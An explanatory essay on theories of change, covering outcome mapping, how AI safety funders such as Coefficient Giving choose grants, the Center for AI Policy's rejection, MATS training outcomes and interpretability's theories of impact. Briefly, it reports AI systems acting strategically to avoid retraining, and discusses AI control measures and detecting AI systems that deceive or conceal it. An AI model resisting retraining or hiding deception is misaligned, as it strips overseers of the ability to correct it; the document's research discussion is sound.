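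Contribution is still a causal claim, though a modest one. If all 500 cyclists would have bought lights that week anyway, the charity contributed nothing. The manual is weak on this point, since Earl and colleagues write that outcome mapping "assumes only that a contribution has been made." The journals list the program's actions next to the partners' changes, and the staff make a logical argument that the two are connected. A journal full of high ratings is therefore evidence that the partners have changed, but not that the program helped. To test whether it helped, the team could ask partners why they acted as they did, or use one of the methods for testing a causal claim within a single case.

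*20 years of outcome mapping* (2021), a restatement of the method, still lists contribution rather than attribution among its four core concepts.

### How it differs from backward mapping

Outcome mapping follows the same order as backward mapping, from a distant goal to activities. The outcome mapping website outcomemapping.ca treats the choice of boundary partners as part of a program's theory, because the choice reflects a view about who matters and whom the program can reach. Progress markers then describe how those partners might get from their present behavior to the outcome challenge.

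People doing backward mapping ask what must be in place, whereas those doing outcome mapping ask who must act differently. Anderson bans verbs from the sticky notes at the early stage of backward mapping, but a progress marker needs a verb because it describes a partner doing something. Describing change this way makes it harder to forget that somebody has to bring it about, but easier to overlook conditions that no partner controls. A backward map for a job-training program can include "jobs are available" as a condition, but outcome mapping has no marker for the job market, which may appear only in the journal's notes on outside factors.

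Progress markers are also looser than preconditions, because partners can reach them in any order and without a deadline. This suits work with people who may find their own way to the goal. But a missed marker is weaker evidence that the plan is wrong than a missing precondition, which is a warning that the plan will fail.

Taplin and colleagues' accountability ceiling serves a similar purpose to the edge of the sphere of influence. In backward mapping, though, each organization chooses how high to set the ceiling, while in outcome mapping the program is accountable only for its influence on its boundary partners.

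### Research meant to influence policy

Policy research fits IDRC's description of long and busy pathways well. In 2013 the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research center, published Chris Barnett and Robbie Gregorowski's *Learning about Theories of Change for the Monitoring and Evaluation of Research*, which draws on three programs that tried to get policymakers to use research. A report may matter less to a decision than a change of personnel or a shift in public opinion. Advocates often work in coalitions, so it is hard to separate one group's part from another's, and policymakers may not accept that anyone else influenced them. Comparison groups are also a problem, because these programs are meant to spread their ideas, including to people who would be in the comparison group.

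The programs were using theories of change in general rather than outcome mapping, but they had trouble at the limits of their influence. In workshops, people spent a lot of time on the final stages of policy change, where their projects had little effect, and argued about what words like "influence" and "inform" meant. One program, Panos Relay, could not fit all the public debate between research and policy into its diagram, so it used a single symbol for the whole process, which became known as the "washing machine." The symbol accurately reflected how little the planners understood the process, but it was too vague for anyone to check whether the process was working as planned.

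In the IDS paper, Barnett and Gregorowski suggest dividing the middle of the chain instead. People first become aware of the research and can get hold of it, then use it, then policy changes, and finally the new policy affects services or poverty. A project can most easily measure its effect on the first two steps. Barnett and Gregorowski also advise teams not to spend too long perfecting the theory at the start, and to collect evidence and revise the theory regularly.

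SHARE, a research consortium on sanitation and hygiene in Africa and Asia, applied outcome mapping to its efforts to get research into use. *Experiences of capacity strengthening in sanitation and hygiene research* reports that each partner received help writing outcome mapping documents, which guided how it carried out, monitored and evaluated these efforts.

*Part of the Team* describes another use of outcome mapping, in a program that trained patients to do health research. The trainees were the first boundary partner. The program hoped they would learn to gather other patients' ideas, support those ideas with sound research, mentor newcomers, and take a confident part in a clinical network for bone and joint health. The team monitored these changes and compared them with what the partners had envisioned. An observer can see whether a patient mentors a newcomer or speaks up in the network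 long before anyone can tell whether care has improved.

### An invented example: an AI policy institute

For example, an institute might want AI companies to report serious accidents involving their systems so that regulators notice dangers early. Its researchers seldom meet legislators, but they know the twelve staff who prepare hearings and draft technology bills for a legislative committee. These twelve become the boundary partner. The outcome challenge describes staff who look for technical evidence before they draft a bill, question companies' claims, and consult experts who disagree with each other.

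The table shows six of the institute's progress markers and the invented results after six months. The ratings follow an example scale from Earl and colleagues, in which 80 percent or more is high, 50 to 79 percent is medium, and anything less is low.

| Grade | Progress marker | Staff who did it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect to see | Attend a briefing on AI accidents | 10 of 12 | High |
| Expect to see | Ask for the data behind the briefing | 7 of 12 | Medium |
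| Like to see | Write questions about accidents for company witnesses | 6 of 12 | Medium |
| Like to see | Call the institute with their own questions before a hearing | 4 of 12 | Low |
| Love to see | Teach new colleagues to check companies' technical claims | 1 of 12 | Low |
| Love to see | Draft a reporting rule and test it against past accidents | 0 of 12 | Low |

The list excludes "the committee passes the bill" because only legislators vote. It also excludes "staff cite the institute's reports" because that would measure the institute's reputation more than the quality of the staff's work.

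On the third marker, six staff members, half the total, have written questions about accidents. In the outcome journal's space for other causes, the team notes that a consumer group sent the committee a list of suggested questions in March. Four of the six copied from that list. The other two asked about a case that the institute had described in its briefing, which is some evidence that the institute contributed to their questions, although they might have read about the case elsewhere.

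The low rating for calls is more useful to the team. When the researchers ask why so few people call, they learn that staff often get two days' notice of a hearing, while the institute takes a week to answer. The institute then starts answering the same day. The journal also records an unexpected change that could reduce the institute's influence on the committee. The staff member who had been teaching her colleagues has left to work for an AI company.

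### The step from behavior to impact

Even if all the ratings rise to high, the institute may not improve safety. The committee could reject the bill. If it becomes law, companies might report only trivial accidents, or the regulator might have too few staff to read the reports. The institute's progress markers would not track any of these failures.

This is the main objection to outcome mapping, and its designers largely concede it. Earl and colleagues say that the connection between a program's results and the impact it seeks becomes "rational, not empirical," meaning that the team has reasons to expect the new behavior to help but does not test whether it does. The 2021 restatement begins from the principle that social and policy changes depend on changes in human behavior. Even if that is true, changing behavior may not be enough to produce those changes, and a program may have picked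 the wrong behavior to change.

The defense is that a project cannot honestly claim more. If AI accidents become rarer five years after the law passes, the companies, the regulator, the courts and new technology may all have contributed, and nobody could calculate the institute's share. Earl and colleagues want donors to hold programs responsible for making progress toward the impact and for becoming more effective, but not for the impact itself. They deny that this lets programs settle for easy results, because the larger improvements depend on the small changes that programs track.

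The defense is convincing about credit, but a team can study the last step without claiming credit for it. For example, researchers could study whether reporting rules prevent accidents by looking at places or industries that already have them, regardless of who persuaded the legislators. Outcome mapping is well justified when the link from behavior to impact is as firmly established as the one in Weiss's example, between quitting smoking and better health. Otherwise, someone has to investigate the link separately. Earl and colleagues leave room for this by presenting their method as a supplement to evaluations of final conditions, so the people who check whether villagers maintain their filters can also test the water.

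Earl and colleagues recommend outcome mapping for programs that have already chosen their direction. They say it is not intended for judging whether an area of work is relevant or for comparing the cost-effectiveness of two approaches. A foundation that has funded the institute can use the journals to see whether legislative staff are changing. A foundation that is still deciding between the institute and a laboratory that works on safer AI systems needs an estimate of how each would affect safety, and that estimate must cover the steps that the progress markers leave out.

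## How AI safety funders use theories of change to choose grants

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a large AI safety funder whose money comes mainly from the foundation Good Ventures. It wants to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe from *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It often has to choose between funding a policy institute and funding a laboratory.

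A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened can't check its results against injury figures after a year or two, as a charity that gives away bicycle lights can. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the harms the field worries about may only appear in the future, which limits what funders can learn about their strategies. Funders therefore have to choose grants largely by judging whether the steps between the grant and lower risk are believable.

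### Goals that might do harm

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) started working on AI safety in 2015. In 2020, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance grants, explained in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that grants were hard to choose because it was difficult to find "intermediate goals", outcomes that would clearly make transformative AI turn out better. For example, stricter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative through economic growth, or it might leave less time to prepare.

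Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", because nobody knows whether the effect will be positive or negative. In his example, two grants of $1 million each have a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. If the first grant fails, it has no effect, so its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. The second grant also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, so its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000, twice the cost per unit of the first grant.

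This danger, like the risk of falling wages in the literacy program, is easy to miss with backward mapping. If a step fails in Weiss's job-training example, the only result is that fewer trainees find work, but with sign uncertainty, every step can go as planned and still leave the world in more danger.

Muehlhauser therefore favored research on how AI might develop and which goals would help, along with scholarships and career advice for people who wanted to work on the problem. He also funded advice for governments, and some research and advocacy for goals he already thought were good, such as better ways to ensure that advanced AI systems are reliable. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a 2025 piece by Berger and Oehlsen, describes the early strategy similarly. It says Coefficient Giving supported academic research, new institutions and training, let its grantees pursue what they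 thought was promising, and funded people who disagreed with each other about the risks.

Funding researcher training was reasonable when funders didn't know which approach would work. A trained researcher can change direction when the evidence changes, whereas a law may be hard to undo. But funding training leaves the hardest steps to the grantees, who still have to find out which goals are good and then achieve them.

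### Three pillars and their causal chains

By 2025, AI was much more capable, the heads of the leading companies had acknowledged the risk of catastrophe, and researchers had seen AI systems act strategically to avoid retraining. Berger and Oehlsen still did not claim to know the best strategy. They wrote that Coefficient Giving would keep "testing out different theories of change" and adapt to what it learned. They sorted its grants into three pillars: visibility, safeguards and capacity. They did not draw a diagram for any pillar, but their reasons and the grants described in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) together imply a causal chain for each.

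Visibility means finding out what new AI systems can do. The chain starts with a grant to researchers who build a test. AI companies or government institutes run the test before a system's release and discover, for example, that the system can help someone design a pathogen. The company or a government then delays the release or adds protections, and fewer people can misuse the system. One of the grants paid for Percy Liang at Stanford University to create Cybench, a test of hacking ability that is now regularly used before the release of advanced models. That is good evidence that people will use such tests, but not that they will delay a release because of a bad result. Berger and Oehlsen accept that tests only identify risks and that safeguards have to reduce them.

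The safeguards pillar has a technical half and a policy half. The theory of change for the technical half is that researchers develop a way to control AI systems, it works on systems more capable than today's, companies adopt it, and it prevents a serious failure. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, works on safety measures that should hold even if an AI system tries to get around them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, now does this kind of work too. But the companies building the most advanced systems also have to adopt the measures, and Berger and Oehlsen say that safety often gets far less investment as companies race to develop more powerful models.

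The companies' willingness is therefore a precondition, like the employers' willingness to hire women in Project Superwoman. In the policy half of the pillar, think tanks work out detailed rules and legislators pass them, so that companies have to take safety measures even if they are unwilling. This approach has political risks of its own.

The capacity pillar consists of courses, scholarships and fellowships. In its theory of change, people learn about AI safety, take jobs in it, and then do useful work on tests, safeguards or policy. The pillar's benefit therefore depends entirely on the other two pillars. MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Many of them presumably applied because they already wanted such a job, so the figure doesn't show how many people the program added to the field. Comparing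 alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help estimate that number. Some alumni work at AI companies, where they might make AI safer or help it advance faster, so sign uncertainty affects this chain as well.

Coefficient Giving has since changed the headings. By late 2026, the page for its AI fund, *Navigating Transformative AI*, listed technical research, governance and policy, capacity building, and new projects that would matter most if transformative AI arrives soon. Timing matters to a theory of change because a ten-year training program would not help if a catastrophe happened in three years.

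### What applicants had to show

Most applicants can offer only part of such a chain. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, a standing invitation to apply for grants, lists theory of change first among its six criteria. Staff ask whether the project has "a plausible strategy for reducing the likelihood and/or severity" of a global catastrophe from transformative AI, and whether the planned activities are "justified by this theory of change." The second question matters because an applicant can describe a convincing way to reduce risk and then ask for money for something that would hardly reduce it.

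The next two criteria, *track record* and *strategic judgment*, are about the applicant. Strategic judgment includes the ability to make good decisions under uncertainty. Under *project risks*, applicants should identify the most serious ways in which the project could fail or do harm, without listing every possible problem. *Cost-effectiveness* covers the budget and any demands on other people, such as collaborators' time. The last criterion is *scale*. A first grant is usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and Coefficient Giving considers a renewal once it has more evidence of success.

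The criterion on risks partly addresses Weiss's worry about stating assumptions openly, because an applicant who admits a serious weakness can get credit for seeing it. But Coefficient Giving says it judges applications "holistically", and it gives no weights, so applicants cannot tell whether the credit will outweigh the damage to their application.

Coefficient Giving suggested that applicants spend no more than an hour on the initial form, assuming they already had a plan. Staff used the form mainly to judge theory of change, track record and strategic judgment. Applicants who passed spent another two to six hours on a full proposal. By comparison, Anderson's planning process for community groups takes about six months. An applicant can summarize a theory of change in an hour but can't find out whether its doubtful links will hold, so the assessment depends heavily on what staff already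 know about the subject.

For research projects, Coefficient Giving also recommended asking whether any of the most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. This is similar to the rehearsal with made-up findings in outcome mapping. The question rules out studies that could not change anyone's decision, but it does not show that decision-makers will read the others.

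### From open applications to finding founders

Coefficient Giving closed this request on January 25, 2026, saying it wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps. In the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff member explained that many of these gaps had attracted no good applications. Finding people to fill them takes far more staff time per dollar than Coefficient Giving's other ways of making grants, so it had to cut other work. Another post, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, gives policy work in neglected countries and security software for AI developers as examples of gaps.

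The public part of the new approach is Project Tailwind, a call for founders that Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*, it employs talent scouts and pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders. The page also compares AI with older industries. Aviation has incident investigators, medicine has trial regulators, and finance has independent auditors, but AI had nothing like them until recently.

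This is backward mapping by the funder. Under the open request, applicants brought a theory of change and the staff judged it. For Tailwind, the staff worked out much of what a safe transition requires, published a list of projects that nobody is doing, and looked for people to do them. Founders can still propose other ideas, and they need their own theory of change. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells them to "articulate a compelling theory of change" and warns that they will have "limited feedback loops", since a nonprofit has no growing revenue to show that its plan is working. The smallest grants, from $200,000 to $2 million, pay founders to develop and test an idea over 9 to 18 months, though they can apply for more money after as little as three months if the work is going well.

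In open applications, people tend to propose what they already do, and the change addresses this weakness. But staff who have decided that an organization should exist may find it harder to be skeptical when someone offers to start it.

Coefficient Giving is also committing more money and deciding on grants faster. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. The August 2026 total alone was $352 million. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for one institute 12 days after first speaking with its founder, Jacob Tsimerman. The institute will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

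The argument for speed is that transformative AI may be only a few years away and organizations need time to hire and grow before they can use larger sums well. If so, a careful decision that comes a year late may be worse than a quick one. But 12 days is little time to find out, for example, whether the mathematicians would want to change fields.

### Scores, recommenders and predictions

Coefficient Giving supplies a large share of the philanthropic money in AI safety and has asked other funders to correct for what it overlooks. Several of these funders choose grants differently.

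In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund says its managers prefer applicants with a clear theory of change, which they define as "a concrete vision" of how the work would reduce AI risk. They will still fund a project with a vaguer case if they think it is good enough. They also consider what additional money would achieve, effects on the wider field, and possible harm, such as speeding up AI progress or making dangerous AI look safe.

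Another of the fund's criteria is *information value*, meaning what funders would learn from a grant even if the project failed. The same team, then part of the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety. Other funders doubted that this kind of public communication was worthwhile, and the managers wanted to find out. The videos later reached hundreds of thousands of people, which partly answered the question, though reaching people is still an early step in the theory of change.

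At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, one manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. The Long-Term Future Fund has described the same procedure, with a threshold that rose from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9.

Averaging fund managers' scores hides their disagreements. If two managers give a project 5 and a third gives it −2, the average is about 2.7, and the Long-Term Future Fund would reject it at a threshold of 2.9. It would approve a project that all three scored at 3. Rejecting the first project is sensible if the −2 reflects a danger the others overlooked, but less so if the third manager just prefers another type of work. The average also doesn't show which causal link a manager doubted.

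The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses outside recommenders to help give away money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer and a large shareholder in the AI company Anthropic. Shapira's *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* describes the 2026 round, which had $20 to $40 million to give away. Six recommenders worked on the main track, and three worked on each of the freedom and fairness tracks. Tallinn publishes his priorities, which include limits on AI training and controls built into hardware, so he provides much of the theory of change and the recommenders look for projects that fit it. They don't have time to check every step in each project's theory of change. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025) writes that he worked well beyond the required hours as a recommender and still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications.

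Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, says its recommendations include quantitative predictions of a grant's key outcomes and their likelihood. If it compares these predictions with what happens, it can learn which steps in a theory of change it tends to misjudge. This is much harder when the theory only describes an outcome as "likely".

Some newer funders start with a narrower theory. For autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Its project categories form a rough chain, in which these countries recognize what is at stake, build leverage, and use it to make AI safer. An applicant can work on one link without defending the whole chain, but the foundation then has to make sure somebody works on the others.

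Governments and AI companies have also funded this field. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has £27 million for about 60 research projects. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI contributed $7.5 million and said its gift would not influence how the project selects grants.

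Funders may soon have far more to spend. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives a best guess of under $5 billion for all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026, and suggests that the field could receive that much every year. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that the next wave of funding depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since done so, but he suspects that existing donors are heavily exposed to a fall in the value of AI companies. If the money arrives, a few grantmakers will have to judge many more theories of change.

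### The Center for AI Policy

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, a rejected applicant, publicly accused these funders of having no proper method. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. His theory of change was that researchers had already produced a dozen good policy ideas, but hardly anyone was turning them into bills or persuading legislators to pass them. Advocates would do both, and the resulting laws would change AI companies' incentives, which he thought research alone could never do. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed.

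After several funders turned the center down, it ran out of money and stopped operating. Green-Lowe published what they had told him.

| Funder | Its answer to the center |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Respect for its policy ideas, but doubts about its political skills and lobbying record; its counterfactual impact was too low for the "especially high bar" that lobbying groups have to clear |
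| Longview Philanthropy | Good work, but AI policy had more promising opportunities than donors could fund |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A standard rejection in March 2024, without reasons because of the number of applications |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Anonymous comments from recommenders, one of whom had mainly relied on the opinions of people in Washington |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A short rejection without reasons |

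Green-Lowe's main criticism was that funders name criteria but do not score them. Coefficient Giving's email might have referred to the center's theory of change, track record and cost-effectiveness, but it did not mention strategic judgment, risks or scale, and it gave no benchmark. Green-Lowe wanted to know how many bills the center should have influenced for $2 million, or how many meetings it should have held with congressional officials. He wrote that if he had known the funders' expectations in 2023, he might have declined the work or directed it at their goals.

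He had an obvious interest in blaming the process. But he published several of the rejections in full, and he sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders a week before publication. He said they corrected some details but nothing that affected his argument. Most of the funders' side comes from emails and conversations he reported, so it may be less complete than his.

Coefficient Giving's email is more informative than Green-Lowe allowed. The funder doubted that the center's lobbying influenced legislators' decisions, and thought the center was better at developing policy ideas, which an ordinary charity could do. It also argued that several other groups were lobbying for AI safety by 2025, so closing the center might have changed little even if its theory of change was sound. Donations to lobbying groups also get less favorable tax treatment, so money for lobbying is scarcer. None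 of this proves that the decision was right, and Green-Lowe could not check it without knowing how strong a lobbying record would have been enough.

He also argued that funders applied a looser standard to research. He could not tell who was supposed to read the papers, why those readers would act differently afterward, or why that would make AI safer. Muehlhauser's sign uncertainty partly answers this. If nobody knows which policies would help, funders are among the readers, and they can use the research to decide what to support. This justifies studies that compare possible goals, but it is a weaker reason to fund another detailed policy proposal that nobody intends to take to a legislature.

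### Would a scoring rubric help?

Green-Lowe wanted funders to use a rubric, a list of criteria with a set number of points for each. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. In those competitions, a rehousing program could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and the organizers published the results. Under his proposal, funders could overrule a score if they explained why in writing.

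One grantmaker responded by citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people try to score well on it. If a funder gives points for meetings with Congress, advocates can arrange hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff. Green-Lowe replied that the funder can also score the quality of the meetings and keep adding factors until cheating is harder than doing the work. He compared this to food inspections, where restaurants know what inspectors look for but still have to wash the dishes to pass.

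His reply works best where the measure is close to the goal. When a homeless person gets an apartment, the program has achieved most of what it set out to do, whereas a meeting in Congress is an early step. A better rubric might accurately measure whether the center lobbied well without showing whether the bill would pass or make AI safer, so funders would have to judge those links separately.

Funders could write down that judgment without creating a target that is easy to manipulate. A funder might estimate the chance of each step: that the center's staff would reach the right legislators, that those legislators would change a bill, that the bill would pass, and that the law would reduce the risk. Green-Lowe would have seen which estimate was lowest and could have disputed it. An applicant can inflate the number of meetings, but evidence that a law would work is harder to fake.

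Another defense of the funders is that good grantmakers disagree. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that the fund has no universal criteria because it deliberately includes people with different principles. He also doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, but the homelessness competitions have them. His point about different principles is stronger, because a single rubric could exclude an unusual project that only one manager understands. Green-Lowe suggested that each manager in such a fund should publish personal criteria, which would keep the variety and still help applicants.

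Staff time is another obstacle. Green-Lowe calculated that Coefficient Giving, which he said gave more than $100 million a year to AI governance, could use 5 percent of a normal overhead budget to fund at least $600,000 of work on rubrics. The money was probably available, but there may have been too few people to do the work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a "tiny number" of advisers who can assess these opportunities.

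The deepest disagreement was over whether anyone can estimate a grant's final effect. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had proposed comparing grants by how many "micro-dooms" they prevent per dollar, where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100 of them. The manager later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgment. Green-Lowe thought that even a rough order of magnitude would be better than nothing. He argued that if funders could not manage that, they should stop picking individual grants and give priority to every plausible project in the most effective category, which he believed was advocacy. But if nobody can estimate even roughly how much a grant reduces the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know that advocacy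 reduces it more than research does.

Scott Alexander, a blogger and grantmaker, has been trying to find out how much people's valuations differ. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 456*, from October 2026, he asked readers who know the field to weight about 80 possible AI safety accomplishments, and in a second survey to predict his own weights. Two people who give different weights in the first survey may disagree about AI, or they may have picked numbers carelessly. When both are predicting Alexander's answers, their own opinions matter less, so more of the remaining difference is noise. If the noise turns out to be large, a single grantmaker's score for a project would depend partly on chance, and averaging several scores would be worth the extra time.

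## How AI safety organizations link their work to lower risk

Most grant applications are private, so outsiders can judge an organization's theory of change only if it publishes one. In 2020 the researcher Michael Aird asked on an online forum whether research organizations draw theory of change diagrams and whether they should make them public. He knew of two public examples, one from the Happier Lives Institute, which studies well-being, and one he had helped make at Convergence Analysis, a research group he had recently left. The Convergence diagram showed activities and hoped-for outcomes but had no arrows to show the causal links between them, partly because there were so many links that arrows would have cluttered it.

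The people who replied disagreed about whether the exercise was worth the time. Staff at the Happier Lives Institute found it painful to state their assumptions and argue about them, but doing so changed what they studied. They surveyed the people they hoped to influence about their worries over measures of well-being and based their research agenda on the answers.

A researcher from a small organization was more skeptical. The researcher argued that if an organization hires people who are good at choosing what to work on, those people already think about the path to impact every day, and a document that condenses their thinking into boxes and arrows will be too simple to help them. The researcher preferred to have one person write down what could be improved and let the core staff discuss the hardest questions.

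Another respondent thought that good daily judgment does not replace planning. This respondent had seen managers try to evaluate a program years after it began, only to find that nobody had recorded how the participants were doing at the start. The respondent also wanted most plans to be public, mainly because leaders think harder about a plan that outsiders will read, and accepted the real risk that leaders will write a plan that is easy to defend instead of one that is useful.

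Public theories of change are now easy to find in AI safety. In 2023 ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, published its theory of change with its assumptions and some risks, such as fellows dropping out. MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, has its fellows write a research plan that includes the danger they are concerned about and a theory of change. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives a one-sentence theory of change for a research agenda. Versions this short show what the researchers hope for but leave out most of the assumptions that someone would need to check.

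### An attempt to compare the organizations

In 2025 Lydia Nottingham tried to find out which AI safety nonprofits would make the best use of an extra donation. She followed the example of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which published its reasoning in its early years. She couldn't evaluate more than fifty organizations at once, so she first looked for a way to group them. The usual division into technical work and policy work did not seem natural to her, because a laboratory that tests AI systems and a group that lobbies for mandatory tests have much the same theory of change.

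She therefore sorted organizations by their goals. *Guarding* means developing checks so that companies build or release an AI system only when it is safe. It includes audits and advocacy for regulation. The Center for AI Policy was one of the guarding groups then looking for donations. *Robustness* means making the systems themselves safer, so that they can pass such checks or operate safely without them. She called other useful work *facilitating*. She also separated organizations that prepare for superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people, because she did not expect today's safety methods to keep working on them without further effort.

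Nottingham then focused on robustness work for superintelligent systems and found thirteen nonprofits. Six were publicly asking for donations: the Center for AI Safety, Simplex, Orthogonal, Coordinal Research, Luthien and CORAL. After about 20 hours of work, she could not say which of the six was best.

Her categories describe what an organization intends, and she had little evidence about whether any of the six would succeed. Often a donor can see only the organization's own appeal for money and perhaps that larger funders have not supported it. The lack of support is hard to interpret, because those funders may have found a serious flaw or may never have received an application. She wanted the large funders to publish more of their reasoning. She also wanted more organizations to explain in public, as Redwood Research had, how their work might help with superintelligent systems.

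Donors can check a published explanation by looking for evidence for each link. In Nottingham's scheme, training programs count as facilitating work, and campaigns for safety laws count as guarding. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, can count as guarding if a company uses it for audits, or as robustness if it changes how a company trains the system.

### Training researchers

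The aim of MATS is to help new researchers tackle the technical and strategic problems that more capable AI systems create. Written out in full, its theory of change looks roughly like this:

1. MATS selects people who could become good AI safety researchers.
2. Twelve weeks with a mentor make them better at research, or better known to employers.
3. They take AI safety jobs that they would not have had otherwise, and do them better than the people whom employers would have hired instead.
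4. Their research produces useful methods or findings.
5. AI companies or governments use the results, and the risk of a catastrophe falls.

MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 program and made about 120 offers. MATS (2026) compared past applications with the ratings that mentors later gave, and found that selecting the right people is difficult. The information in an application explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in ratings, depending on the year. A coding test predicted who would get in, but not how mentors would rate them. The ratings are also a rough measure, because mentors score fellows on several qualities but the scores mostly rise and fall together, as if each mentor had formed one general impression.

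MATS has described its real problem as choosing the mentors, and through them the fellows, who will most reduce catastrophic risk. Nobody can observe their effect on this risk when the offers go out, or twelve weeks later, so a program with excellent ratings could still be training people for work that makes little difference.

Most of the evidence that fellows learn something is self-reported. MATS surveyed 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025 about how the program had helped them. They most often mentioned greater research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Alumni who are doing well are more likely to answer such a survey, and MATS warns that the answers are not a controlled estimate of the program's effect.

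These answers have different implications for the rest of the chain. The field gains when a fellow becomes a better researcher. A stronger résumé may only decide which of two equally good candidates gets a job, though it can also help an employer notice someone it would have missed.

There is much more evidence about where alumni work. MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it called for applications to its summer 2026 program. The often-quoted figure that 80 percent of alumni work in AI safety and security covers only those who graduated before 2025. That cutoff is reasonable because many recent fellows have not settled into a job. MATS also counts more than 200 alumni at specific employers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. Outsiders could check many of these jobs.

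An older survey shows how much a percentage like this can depend on who answers. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78 percent of respondents were doing research on AI alignment or control, meaning work to make AI systems behave as people intend or to limit the damage if they do not. But only 72 people replied, or 46 percent of the alumni of the first four programs, so about 56 of roughly 157 alumni said they did this research. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the others did such research, to 90 percent, if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey alone cannot show where.

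To estimate how many people MATS added to the field, an evaluator could compare the summer 2026 fellows with the roughly 63 applicants on the waiting list. Suppose that two years later, 70 percent of the 120 fellows work in AI safety, as do 55 percent of the waiting-list applicants who never got a place. The program could report 84 fellows in the field, but the difference of 15 percentage points between the groups suggests that it added 18 people. Even this estimate might be too high, because mentors ranked the fellows above the applicants on the waiting list, so the fellows might have been more likely to enter the field even without the program.

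MATS also reports that its fellows have helped write more than 150 papers, which other researchers have cited over 7,400 times, and that about 10 percent of alumni have founded AI safety organizations, including Apollo Research. Citations are evidence that other researchers use the work, but weaker evidence that it makes AI safer, since a widely cited paper may lead only to more papers.

In the 2024 survey, three alumni described what they did as "working/interning on AI capabilities", which means making AI more powerful. They are a small part of the group, but a program that counts its placements as benefits should also count these three as possible harms.

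The theory of change for training programs ends with other people using the alumni's research, so its last steps depend on what the alumni study. Interpretability is one of the main subjects.

### Looking inside AI systems

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers choose the training method but do not write the rules the finished system follows, so they often cannot explain what it does. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which calculations inside the network produce its behavior.

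Interpretability research seems helpful for AI safety, but it is hard to explain how. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, who then worked at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments he had heard for how it might help. Researchers might learn why a system misbehaves and use that to improve other safety methods. They might also audit a system before its release, show skeptics an example of a dangerous system, or give regulators a way to check companies. Nanda wrote the list in one to three hours and did not claim that all the arguments were good.

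He also asked a small discussion group to score them. Improving other safety research came first, and checking a system for deception came second. Letting rival developers inspect each other's systems, so that they could trust each other more, came last. Checking for deception has this theory of change:

1. Researchers find signs inside a system that show whether it is deceiving people.
2. The signs are reliable even in very advanced systems that might conceal them.
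3. A developer uses them before a release and finds a problem that ordinary tests missed.
4. The developer fixes the system or does not release it.
5. Other developers do not release a similar system, so the danger does not simply move elsewhere.

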